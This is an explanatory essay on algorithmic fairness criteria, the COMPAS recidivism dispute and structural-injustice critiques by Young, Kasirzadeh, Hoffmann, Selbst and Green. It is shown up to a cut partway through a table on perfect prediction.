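# Structural critiques of algorithmic fairness: why judging one decision at a time can miss injustice across a whole path through life

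## How algorithms decide about people, and what fairness criteria check

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to make decisions about people based on statistical predictions. One person can be subject to many such predictions over the years. For example, a girl might apply at eleven to a selective school that ranks children by predicted exam results. At nineteen she asks a bank for a loan to pay for a training course, and the bank scores how likely she is to repay. At twenty-two she applies for a job, and software scores her application before any recruiter opens it. Burrows (2026) observes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many US workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

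The three decisions about the applicant are connected. The bank's score depends partly on her schooling, and the employer's score depends partly on the course that the loan would have paid for. They are part of a pathway, the sequence of decisions and conditions through which a person gains or loses access to goods such as education, work and housing. Suppose the school, the bank and the employer each test their own model and find that it treats her social group like any other. Can every decision be fair and the whole pathway still be unjust? Most research on algorithmic fairness has studied single decisions, and it has produced precise tests for them. The dispute about pathways is largely about what those tests leave out, so this section explains the tests first.

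### From past cases to a decision

A developer builds a predictive model from records of past cases with known outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the examples of successful employees, borrowers who repaid their loans and prisoners who reoffended after release. Each record pairs a person's features, such as age, grades or earlier arrests, with what happened afterwards. Training adjusts the weight the model gives each feature until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The finished model then gives each new person a score, in effect an estimate of how often people with similar features had the outcome.

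Such a score describes a set of people. If a tool gives a hundred defendants a 70% chance of reoffending and seventy of them do, the tool was accurate, although it did not identify the thirty who would not. The recorded outcome is also often a stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know. For example, courts want to know about crimes, but the records that developers use mostly contain arrests.

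Decision-makers usually turn a score into a decision by setting a threshold. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) treats defendants whose score exceeds a chosen cutoff as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. Lowering the cutoff catches more of the people who will reoffend but also flags more who will not, so where to put it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as mistakenly flagging someone. In many settings a person makes the final decision, such as a judge who reads the risk score before ruling on bail.

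Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether they had the predicted outcome. Nearly all the well-known fairness criteria compare ratios of the counts in these categories across groups. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, also matters a great deal.

### The criteria

Demographic parity, the simplest criterion, requires the model to select or flag the same share of every group. An auditor can check it without knowing anyone's actual outcome. Chouldechova, who calls it statistical parity, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may favour proportional selection, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. If the outcome is more common in some groups than in others, even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity, because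 it would flag exactly the people who have the outcome.

The four-fifths rule in US employment practice is a looser version of demographic parity. Under the EEOC's (1978) guidelines on employee selection, a selection rate below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as "evidence of adverse impact". If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.70, which is below 0.80, and a gap that large in samples of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. If the employer had instead hired six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but chance could easily produce it, and under the guidelines such a difference may not amount to adverse impact. A gap that passes the four-fifths test can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.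 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, and according to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026.

Separation, which takes outcomes into account, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are not flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly describes the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. That is the share of flags that are wrong, which can be equal across groups even when their false positive rates are far apart.

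The equal opportunity criterion keeps one half of separation, the requirement that qualified people be selected at the same rate in every group. For example, if 70% of the men who would do the job well get an interview, 70% of the women who would do it well must get one too. The criterion does not restrict how the model treats unqualified applicants. Both equal opportunity and separation are hard to check in practice, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and a bank does not see whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

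Sufficiency requires that the same prediction be right equally often in every group, so that people labelled "high risk" are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give a practical reason for this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. For a tool that only flags or does not flag, sufficiency requires that flagged people be equally likely to reoffend in every group, and that the same be true of unflagged people. The requirement for flagged people is called predictive parity.

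Separation and sufficiency can both be defended by the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, so the maxim alone is no reason to prefer one to the other. The two criteria define "alike" differently. According to Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, two people are alike under separation if they have the same outcome, and under sufficiency if the outcome was equally probable for both.

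### The COMPAS dispute

This difference became the subject of a public dispute in 2016. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk tool that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire, and race is not one of its inputs. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of people arrested there and matched them with court and jail records for the following two years.

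ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest within two years, 805 had received a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. Among white defendants, the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23%. COMPAS had also rated as low risk 48% of the white defendants who did have a new arrest, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who did. ProPublica counted medium scores as "higher risk", and some critics thought that cutoff too low. When only high scores were counted, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants, up from 1.9 times.

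Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge needs to know what a defendant's score implies, and COMPAS did well by that measure. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labeled higher-risk were arrested again. Several academics sided with the company, and Chouldechova's reanalysis confirmed that the scores were approximately calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates in both groups. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to defendants, especially those the tool had wrongly labeled as future criminals.

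Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates can translate into a gap in penalties. Suppose a court gives every high-risk defendant the same penalty and every low-risk defendant the same lighter one. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups then equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If a high-risk label adds thirty days in jail, the Broward County rates imply that, among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants. Judges do not follow scores this mechanically, so the figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Florida.

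*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in constructing its two-year sample, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes how often a label turned out to be right, the quantity Northpointe relied on. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

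### Why the criteria conflict

Each side in the dispute could point to a real property of the same tool because the base rates differed between groups. In the data ProPublica released, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. Such a difference is enough to make separation and sufficiency conflict.

For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second.

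| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not | 500 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of true cases caught | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model catches true cases equally well in both. Yet a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. The 200 mistaken flags there fall on only 500 people, while in the second group 80 mistaken flags are spread over 800. (The model does not even achieve full sufficiency. The absence of a flag is right for 300 of 500 people in the first group, or 60%, and for 720 of 800 in the second, or 90%. Equal reliability of flags is all that the conflict needs.)

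The general relation takes three steps. Let p be the base rate, v the share of flags that are right, and c the share of true cases that the model catches. In a group of N people, the number of correct flags is N × p × c. For every correct flag there are (1 − v) / v mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the N × (1 − p) people who do not have the outcome gives Chouldechova's formula:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

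This is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40%, for the first group and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10%, for the second. Because v and c are the same in both groups, only the first term differs, and it depends only on the base rate.

A designer who dislikes this result can change how many people the model flags, but that shifts the imbalance to another measure. The model could flag fewer people in the first group, say 75 rightly and 50 wrongly. Its flags in that group would still be right 60% of the time and the false positive rate would drop to 10%, but it would catch 15% of the group's true cases, compared with 60% of the second group's. Alternatively, the model could flag more people in the second group, until it wrongly flags 320 of the 800 without the outcome. If it still catches 120 true cases in that group, the false positive rates match at 40%, but a flag there is right only 27% of the time, so a judge or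 lender would have good reason to discount it.

The same table can describe loans if "has the outcome" means "would repay" and a flag means approval. The bank then satisfies the equal opportunity criterion because it approves 60% of creditworthy applicants in each group. It fails demographic parity because its approval rates are 50% and 20%. The ratio between them is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The false positives are now people who receive a loan they will not repay, and whether the loan helps or harms them depends on what default does to them.

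Under the formula, the conflict disappears in two situations. If base rates are equal, the first term is the same for both groups, so equal v and c give equal false positive rates. If prediction is perfect, v is 1, the middle term is zero, and nobody is wrongly flagged in either group. For tools that issue probability scores, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can meet three conditions at once only in these two situations: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and so do people who do not have it. Even with equal base rates, the guaranteed way to meet all three is to give everybody the same score, which they concede is not very informative.

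The same paper shows that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the population is close to one of the two exceptions. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of human judges who assign probabilities faces the same constraint as a machine. The result, widely known as the impossibility of fairness, is therefore a poor argument for preferring human decision-makers to algorithms. When a tool is imperfect and base rates are unequal, whoever chooses the criterion has to decide which complaint to leave unaddressed.

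### What the criteria have in common

An auditor can compute all of these criteria from the data of a single decision. Each one requires a group label and the model's score or decision for every person. Separation, sufficiency and the equal opportunity criterion also require a record of what happened afterwards. The EEOC's guidelines are slightly broader. They apply first to the total selection process for a job, including all its tests and interviews, and only then to its parts, but they still cover only one job with one employer.

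Fairness in this sense can be called single-decision fairness, because it is assessed from the inputs and outputs of one decision, without considering what comes before or after. The calculation takes the base rates as given. The example above does not account for why half of one group and a fifth of the other have the outcome, or how a flag affects someone's next ten years. Green traces the impossibility result itself to this restriction. The bank assessing the applicant described at the start can satisfy whichever criterion it prefers using its own loan files, which include her schooling as a feature but not how the school chose its pupils.

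## Structural injustice and life chances

Deliberate discrimination may explain part of a gap in base rates between two groups. But a group can also do worse because of how ordinary markets, rules and habits combine, even where nobody meant to harm it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called this structural injustice, and critics of single-decision fairness have drawn heavily on her account.

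### The case of Sandy

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) introduces structural injustice with a fictional case. Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her city apartment building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to move. Her commute by bus already takes more than three hours a day, so she looks for somewhere closer to work. Most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments are very expensive. Most of the suburban apartments she can afford are on the other side of the city. Sandy decides that she will need a car and spends her savings on the down payment. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from her job. The landlord, like most landlords, requires a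 deposit of three months' rent. Sandy no longer has the money and now faces homelessness.

Young argues that Sandy suffers an injustice because neither her own conduct nor chance explains her situation. She has a steady job and follows the rules, and a shortage of decent, affordable housing is predictable in a prosperous market economy without large-scale non-profit building. No one can trace the shortage to a few culprits, because renters, home buyers, lenders, developers, land use regulators and transport planners all contribute to it, mostly by doing what people in their positions normally do. For example, professionals who want to live downtown give investors a reason to finance conversions like the one in Sandy's building, but nobody can show that a particular buyer caused her to lose the apartment.

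Sandy contributes too, because she wants to live in the suburbs, partly because people generally regard them as safer and more comfortable than the city. As more people act on that belief, the suburbs gain better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and resources, which makes the belief more accurate. The demand for suburban homes also helps push rents there above what Sandy can afford. Young therefore describes social structures as processes that people sustain through their actions. These structures include rules and routines, but also physical things such as highways and rail lines. Earlier planners chose their routes, which now limit where someone without a car can live.

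*State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) retells Sandy's story as one in which everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently. In Young's lecture, however, Sandy's old building was "falling apart and poorly maintained", and Young later says that landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and some form of punishment. The landlord may therefore have wronged Sandy. But if he had sold a well-kept building to the same developer, she would have faced the same rents, bus routes and deposit rule. A case of structural injustice can include individual wrongs that do not explain the outcome.

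The complaint is about Sandy's position more than about Sandy herself. If a relative had lent her the deposit, she would have taken the apartment, but the city would have had no more affordable homes, and another low-paid tenant might have gone without one. If a housing office used an algorithm to rank applicants for the subsidy, the wait would still be two years, even if the algorithm satisfied separation or sufficiency.

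### What the definition covers

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) writes that structural injustice exists when the combined effect of what people do within institutions puts a large category of people under a standing threat of being dominated or of lacking the means to develop and use their abilities. Under her definition, the same processes also give other people the power to dominate or abundant resources. Later philosophers usually quote the version in her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, five years after her death, and reviewed by Risse (2011). That version replaces abundant resources with a wide range of opportunities.

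Young distinguishes this kind of wrong from an individual's wrongful act and from a state's deliberately repressive policy. Sandy would have suffered the first if a landlord had turned her away because of her religion, and the second if a law had barred single mothers from renting. If lightning had burned down her building, that would have been bad luck, although a city that left her without shelter afterwards might still be unjust.

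Structural injustice is hard to separate from state policy, since zoning and subsidy budgets are also state decisions. A zoning board that allows only single-family houses near the mall because residents like quiet streets contributes to structural injustice. If the board passed the same rule to keep Black families out, it would commit a deliberate wrong, even though the effect on rents would be the same. The two cases differ in the board's purpose, which someone looking only at rents and vacancies could not see.

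The global clothing industry, Young's other main example, fits both halves of the definition because the same process threatens workers and gives others an advantage. She describes how the US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which organised a chain of small factories and people sewing at home. People in such factories typically work ten to sixteen hours a day in peak season, and employers often fire those who are too ill to work. Workers' wages often come to less than 6% of the retail price. Factory owners can say with some truth that competitors would undercut them if they paid more, while the big retailers at the top of the chain usually make large profits.

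A shift to online shopping, by contrast, can do structural harm without meeting the definition. In his chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff describes millions of customers changing their habits without meaning any harm, while hundreds or thousands of shops lose trade. But a shop owner who makes a smaller but still decent profit does not face domination and has not lost the means to develop her abilities. Wolff's example of smoke from household fires does not meet the second half of the definition instead. If everyone burns wood gathered from the forest and breathes the smoke, the harm may be serious, but it gives nobody power or opportunities at someone else's expense. Wolff adds that a society still has strong reason to deal with harms of this kind.

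### Life chances and the basic structure

Structural injustice, as Young defines it, threatens something close to what sociologists call life chances. The term comes from Max Weber, who grouped people into classes by their shared chances of obtaining goods and living conditions through the market. Ralf Dahrendorf later analysed life chances as a function of options, the choices open to someone, and "ligatures", the social bonds that give those choices a point. The peace researcher Johan Galtung, whom Wolff treats as a forerunner of Young, wrote in 1969 of violence built into social structures that "shows up as unequal power and consequently as unequal life chances". Here, the term means the likelihood that someone starting from a given social position will attain the goods a society offers.

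A life chance and a risk score describe different groups of people. A bank's risk score compares a loan applicant with past borrowers who had similar schooling, income and credit records, all of which her path through life has already shaped. Her life chances depend on how children who started where she did usually fare, including the many who never got as far as applying for a loan. The bank has no records of those people, so an audit of its files will miss them.

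Comparing people by starting position also separates what happened to them from what they chose. Wolff cites the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, who pointed out that in 1999 infant mortality was more than twice as high among Black Americans as among white Americans. The infants' own choices did not cause that gap. The figure does not identify the causes, though, so anyone who calls the gap a structural injustice still has to show how social processes produce it.

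Before Young, John Rawls argued that justice is mainly about structures, and he made the "basic structure" of society its first subject. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* he defines this as the way the major social institutions fit together into one system, assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape the division of advantages. One of his reasons for putting it first is that these institutions affect people deeply and from birth, because they set starting positions that nobody chooses.

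Rawls's other main reason is that fair transactions do not by themselves maintain the conditions that make transactions fair. Suppose a thousand households start with equal plots of land and trade freely and honestly. Some have bad harvests and sell, others save and buy, and parents leave what they own to their children. After several generations, a few families may own most of the land, and the landless may have to accept almost any terms of work. Yet every sale was fair by the usual standards, and no buyer could have foreseen the result or prevented it alone. Rawls concluded that institutions such as taxation and public education have to maintain the conditions for fair transactions, and that individuals can then pursue their own aims under fairly simple rules.

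This reasoning can support either side in the dispute about algorithms. It implies that a bank's fair treatment of each applicant does not prove that credit is justly distributed, let alone that society is just. But it also gives different institutions different responsibilities. Rawls could say that the bank should follow its rules honestly and that the legislature should attend to schools and inheritance. On that view, a bank that meets a reasonable fairness criterion may have done its part, provided other institutions are doing theirs.

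Young accepts Rawls's starting point but includes more in the structure. Rawls names the legal system, markets, property and the family. Young adds social norms, the built environment and the kinds of positions that the division of labour creates. Rawls's own first reason seems to support this broader view. If institutions matter because they affect people deeply and from birth, then a widespread preference for suburbs matters too, even though no legislature enacted it. Someone who wants to limit the basic structure to formal institutions needs a further reason, such as the value of leaving people free to choose where they live.

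### Kasirzadeh's argument against fairness metrics

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies Young's account to algorithms. Her main example resembles Sandy's case. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, lives in a city where a technology company's expansion has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she cannot afford another apartment. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans and allocates them with an algorithm that meets an equality of opportunity metric. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice". Kasirzadeh argues that Mandy will probably sink into debt because the rents have not changed.

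Her general argument has three premises, the last of which she leaves unstated:

1. Fairness metrics express principles of local distributive justice. They concern how one algorithm spreads goods, such as loans or accurate predictions, among the people it affects.
2. Some injustices are not problems of local distribution.
3. A metric that expresses a principle of local distribution can register only problems of local distribution.

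It follows that fairness metrics cannot detect some injustices. The first premise is fairly secure, since Kasirzadeh claims it only for most metrics and names proposals about fair procedures as exceptions. The argument depends mainly on the metrics being local, which is true of every single-decision criterion, so it matters less whether sufficiency, which concerns what a score means, distributes anything.

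The second premise is more vulnerable. Kasirzadeh's preprint says that some injustices may lack "distributive solutions", which the published version narrows to "local distributive solutions". A defender of distributive justice has a strong reply to the earlier wording. Sandy and Mandy lack affordable housing, money and bargaining power, and a government can distribute all of these more fairly through public housing, rent support or changes to zoning. Rawls's theory is itself a theory of distribution, and it applies to the whole basic structure of society. Kasirzadeh cites several attempts to turn Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity into a metric, but these apply the principle to a single allocation, which he did not design it for.

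Adding "local" makes the premise hard to deny, but it also lets a follower of Rawls accept the whole argument. The remaining disagreement is whether every injustice is distributive in the wider sense. A defender of the distributive view can treat power as another good to distribute. Young argued in earlier work that power is a relation between people, and that talking about how much of it people have hides how institutions make decisions. For example, giving a tenants' association a vote on rents would change who decides even if every rent stayed the same. Kasirzadeh goes further and claims that distributive solutions can never break long cycles of inequality because they deal only with outcomes. This does not follow, because an inheritance tax that pays for schools redistributes money and also changes where the next generation starts.

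The third premise is true of existing metrics but not of measurement in general, since researchers can also try to quantify structural injustice directly. Even an ordinary metric partly reflects structural injustice through unequal base rates, but a lender can meet the fairness criterion without anyone having to explain why those rates differ.

The example of Mandy is weaker than the argument it illustrates. If she is likely to default, she does not count as a qualified applicant, so the equal opportunity criterion gives the company no reason to lend to her. If she instead repaid the loan but ruined her family in doing so, the company would record a success. That version would support Kasirzadeh's point better, because the company's measure of success would leave out the loan's effect on Mandy's life.

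Kasirzadeh describes structural and distributive justice as complements and accepts that some metrics can make local outcomes fairer. She also says that the fairness of the loan allocation is largely irrelevant while the company keeps driving up rents. This may be true of the loans' effect on the city's housing, but it is less convincing for an applicant who would have benefited from a loan and was denied one because the model made more mistakes about people like her.

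### Hoffmann's three limits

Kasirzadeh's main criticism of work on algorithmic fairness is about its scope. In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that such work risks repeating three limits of US antidiscrimination law.

Hoffmann first criticises the law's focus on "bad actors". She draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that the Supreme Court had narrowed discrimination law through its treatment of fault and causation. Victims had to identify a blameworthy perpetrator and show that this person's conduct, isolated from all other conditions, had caused the harm. Under such rules, nobody could bring a claim about a housing shortage. Hoffmann sees the same focus in efforts to find the blind spots of particular designers. When researchers accept that nobody intended a bias, they often look for "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" instead, and treat whatever they cannot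 trace to such a source as outside their responsibility. She is equally sceptical of unconscious-bias training, in which companies treat prejudice as something that enters people from outside and that a few seminars can remove.

Looking for a faulty component still makes sense when there is one. Hoffmann objects to those who look no further, and she acknowledges that legal scholars have paid much more attention to structural causes in recent decades.

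The second limit she identifies is thinking along a single axis, such as race or gender. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men in claims about race and with white women in claims about gender. An audit that checks race and gender separately could repeat this problem. Suppose an employer has 50 applicants from each of four groups and hires 25 white men, 25 Black men, 25 white women and 15 Black women. The hiring rate is 50% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, and 50% for men and 40% for women. Both ratios are 0.8, just enough to meet the four-fifths rule. But the rate for Black women is 30%, which is 0.6 times the rate for each of the other groups.

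Testing every combination of attributes would expose this gap. Hoffmann calls a proposal to do so an improvement but considers it insufficient, because Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality also concerns how institutions create and rank social categories. She adds that courts and researchers pay more attention to who loses than to who gains. Equal error rates can hide the advantages some groups have. If a fraud detector flags 5% of innocent rich people and 5% of innocent poor people, it meets one of separation's two requirements, but the rich have more time and money to contest the mistake. This is one of Hoffmann's more practical points, because an auditor could measure the difference by following up with the people flagged.

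The third limit is the focus on a narrow set of goods, namely rights, opportunities and material resources. A wheelchair user may have the same legal right as anyone else to work in a building but be unable to get in because the entrance has steps. Hoffmann also cites Safiya Noble's study of Google search, which found that searches for "black girls" returned degrading results. Compensation can replace lost money, but Hoffmann doubts that it can repair an attack on someone's dignity. A defender of distributive justice might answer that Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes, though this leaves open how a society could distribute respect.

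Assessing a whole pathway instead of one decision would not answer this objection. Researchers could follow people from school to retirement, record every job and loan, and still miss how search results had shaped what others thought of them. Hoffmann also argues that the focus on rights, opportunities and resources has not worked for the most oppressed groups, citing mass incarceration and growing racial wealth gaps. This evidence is thin, because those problems might have been worse without antidiscrimination law. She also accepts that focusing on these goods can help people and may be part of future solutions.

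### Objections to the concept

One worry is that people can call almost any loss a structural injustice. Wolff, who accepts much of Young's account, warns that appeals to structure can be intellectually lazy. He cites the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's research on working-class white Americans who supported Donald Trump. They blamed their declining prospects on a system that favoured other groups. Wolff observes that people who blame the system for their own misfortune rarely do the same for other people's misfortune, which they tend to attribute to individual choices.

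Wolff sets four conditions for calling something a structural injustice: a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust. Social scientists can investigate the first three. For the fourth, Wolff suggests that it may be enough if the harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged, or if it upsets plans that people had good reason to make. For example, a family might move to an area for its bus service and then lose the service at short notice. These conditions make the concept more precise, but they also mean that it cannot replace a theory of justice. Someone who finds distributive theories too narrow may still need one to explain why the harm is unjust.

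Young's definition may also be too strict. It requires that others gain power or opportunities from the same process, and Wolff doubts that every deprivation benefits someone. If somebody did profit from Sandy's predicament, that person would seem to owe her compensation, and the case would lose what made it puzzling. Wolff prefers to read the definition as a sufficient condition and to treat severe vulnerability as the central harm. On this reading, a group could suffer structural injustice even if nobody benefited.

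Other critics object that Young lets wrongdoers off. Madison Powers and Ruth Faden argue that powerful people and companies can deliberately create structures that trap others, and Wolff agrees that this may be true even of sweatshops. Young's reply is partly convincing. In her lecture, she says banks deserve blame and punishment for redlining, which means denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. She also holds sweatshop managers liable when they break labour law or hire thugs to beat workers, but adds that convicting them does not absolve the companies that sell the clothes or the customers who buy them.

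Her reply works less well for powerful organisations that break no law. The technology company is clearly the main contributor to Mandy's troubles, yet Kasirzadeh still calls them structural. McKeown's chapter in the 2024 volume covers such cases by distinguishing pure, avoidable and deliberate structural injustice. In the avoidable kind, powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and in the deliberate kind they maintain it for their own benefit.

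Wolff describes how a structure can come to serve the powerful without any plan. Every practice has unintended effects. People with influence get a practice changed when it hurts them, but a practice that hurts others usually continues. Over time, the surviving practices tend to protect existing advantages. People who notice this and leave things as they are are involved in the injustice, even though they did not design it. Young tries to explain what they owe with a theory that bases responsibility on taking part in a structure instead of on blame.

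## The argument against judging a decision in isolation

Young writes about society at large, but some researchers in fair machine learning have made a related criticism of their own field. Programmers learn early to treat a component as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs, so that they can work on it without thinking about everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit misleads people who try to build fair systems.

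### The framing trap

Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is meant to hold. They describe three frames a researcher can choose. In the algorithmic frame, the researcher asks only how well a model predicts the recorded outcomes, so questions of fairness cannot arise. The data frame adds the model's inputs and outputs, including each person's group. Separation, sufficiency and the other criteria belong to this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that use the model.

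They use bail as an example. A risk tool produces a score, but the outcome for the defendant depends on whether the judge orders release, bail or detention, and judges do not follow scores consistently. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its tool wrongly labels as high-risk 20% of the defendants who would not reoffend in each of two groups. If judges detain only people with that label, 90% of them in one group and 60% in the other, the court wrongly detains 18% of the defendants who would not reoffend in the first group and 12% in the second, even though the tool meets the vendor's guarantee.

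*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites a similar case in Kentucky, where researchers found that introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. The researchers ruled out the explanation that the scores were more biased than the judges. They attributed the gap to the regional difference, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

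A vendor, or the court that buys its tool, falls into the trap by concluding that bail decisions are now fair because the tool has equal error rates. Claiming only that the error rates are equal is not a mistake. Selbst and colleagues go further and hold that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, so applying the word to a tool on its own is a category error. Narayanan agrees. This stronger claim is harder to accept. If a bank's model took ten points off the score of every applicant with a foreign surname, most people would call the model unfair even if they knew nothing about the wider credit market.

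The bail example also leaves open how much context to consider. It includes the judge, but not the defendant's childhood or what happens to someone who loses a job while in jail. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, identifies treating individuals as isolated data points as one of two basic limits of the field, but looks mainly at networks and rankings. One of Ferrara's examples is a route planner that improves traffic overall while steering customers away from the shops in certain neighbourhoods. Green considers both the conditions that shape people before a decision and what the decision does to them afterwards.

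### Formal and substantive equality

Green borrows a distinction from legal and political philosophy. Formal equality requires treating people the same if they are alike in the relevant respect. In practice, this usually means judging everyone by the same standard, using only their characteristics at the time of the decision. A college that admits applicants strictly on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, even if one group of applicants went to much worse schools.

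Substantive equality is concerned with social hierarchies, in which dominant groups treat others as inferior and differences in rank produce differences in resources. Its supporters, including the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, want to remove the conditions that keep these hierarchies in place. They can accept that people differ in talent and that companies have managers, provided the managers answer to the people below them.

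US discrimination law includes both formal and substantive equality. The ban on disparate treatment, which stops an employer from treating people differently because of their race or sex, is formal. The law on disparate impact, which covers neutral rules that disproportionately burden disadvantaged groups, is substantive, though Green thinks only partly so.

Green objects that research on algorithmic fairness has adopted formal equality without much argument. He calls the result "formal algorithmic fairness" and thinks it explains why the conflict between separation and sufficiency looks like a dead end.

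### Two responses that Green rejects

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is an example of what Green calls the fair contest response. On this view, a court should judge defendants only by how likely they are to reoffend. The company argued that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants is the natural result of unbiased scoring when groups "happen to have different distributions of scores".

Green objects to the phrase "happen to" because, he argues, past and present discrimination created the conditions in which Black Americans are at higher risk of committing crimes. He accepts that the difference in risk is real, and larger than biased policing and arrest records can explain. Better data would therefore not answer his objection, though it would answer critics whose main complaint about risk tools is bad data. He also objects that the fair contest response ignores what the court does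 with the prediction. Detention before trial takes away a defendant's freedom, makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen questions the same response while still considering only a single decision. Defenders of the response assume that fairness is a matter of calibration. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring amounts to unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

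The other approach, which Green calls the formalism response, is to trade the criteria off against each other. Its supporters see a benefit in this, because setting numerical priorities forces a court to say openly what it values. Green replies that both criteria are inadequate. Sufficiency reproduces existing inequality, while enforcing separation could require a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, which would often violate disparate treatment law. He also argues that the exercise narrows the debate, because a court choosing between error rates has already accepted that its only options are to release people or jail them.

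*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) similarly criticizes research that trades fairness against accuracy. When researchers frame the problem this way, accuracy becomes the default, and somebody has to justify giving up any of it for fairness.

A supporter of the formalism response could say, correctly, that a legislature can choose error rates this year and reform bail next year. But even the choice of error rates depends on facts about what happens after the decision. As Selbst and colleagues point out, mathematics cannot settle which errors matter most. In a first screening of job applications, a wrong rejection ends the application, while a wrong acceptance makes a little extra work for the employer. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail.

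### The perfect predictor

Green's central test is to imagine that the tool makes no mistakes. In the example from the first section, 500 of the 1,000 people in one group have the predicted outcome, as do 200 of the 1,000 in the other. Suppose the outcome is a new offence and the court detains everyone the tool flags.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
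| Detained using the imperfect model | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, people who would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Detained using a perfect model | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, people who would not reoffend | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the group detained, with either model | 50% | 20% |

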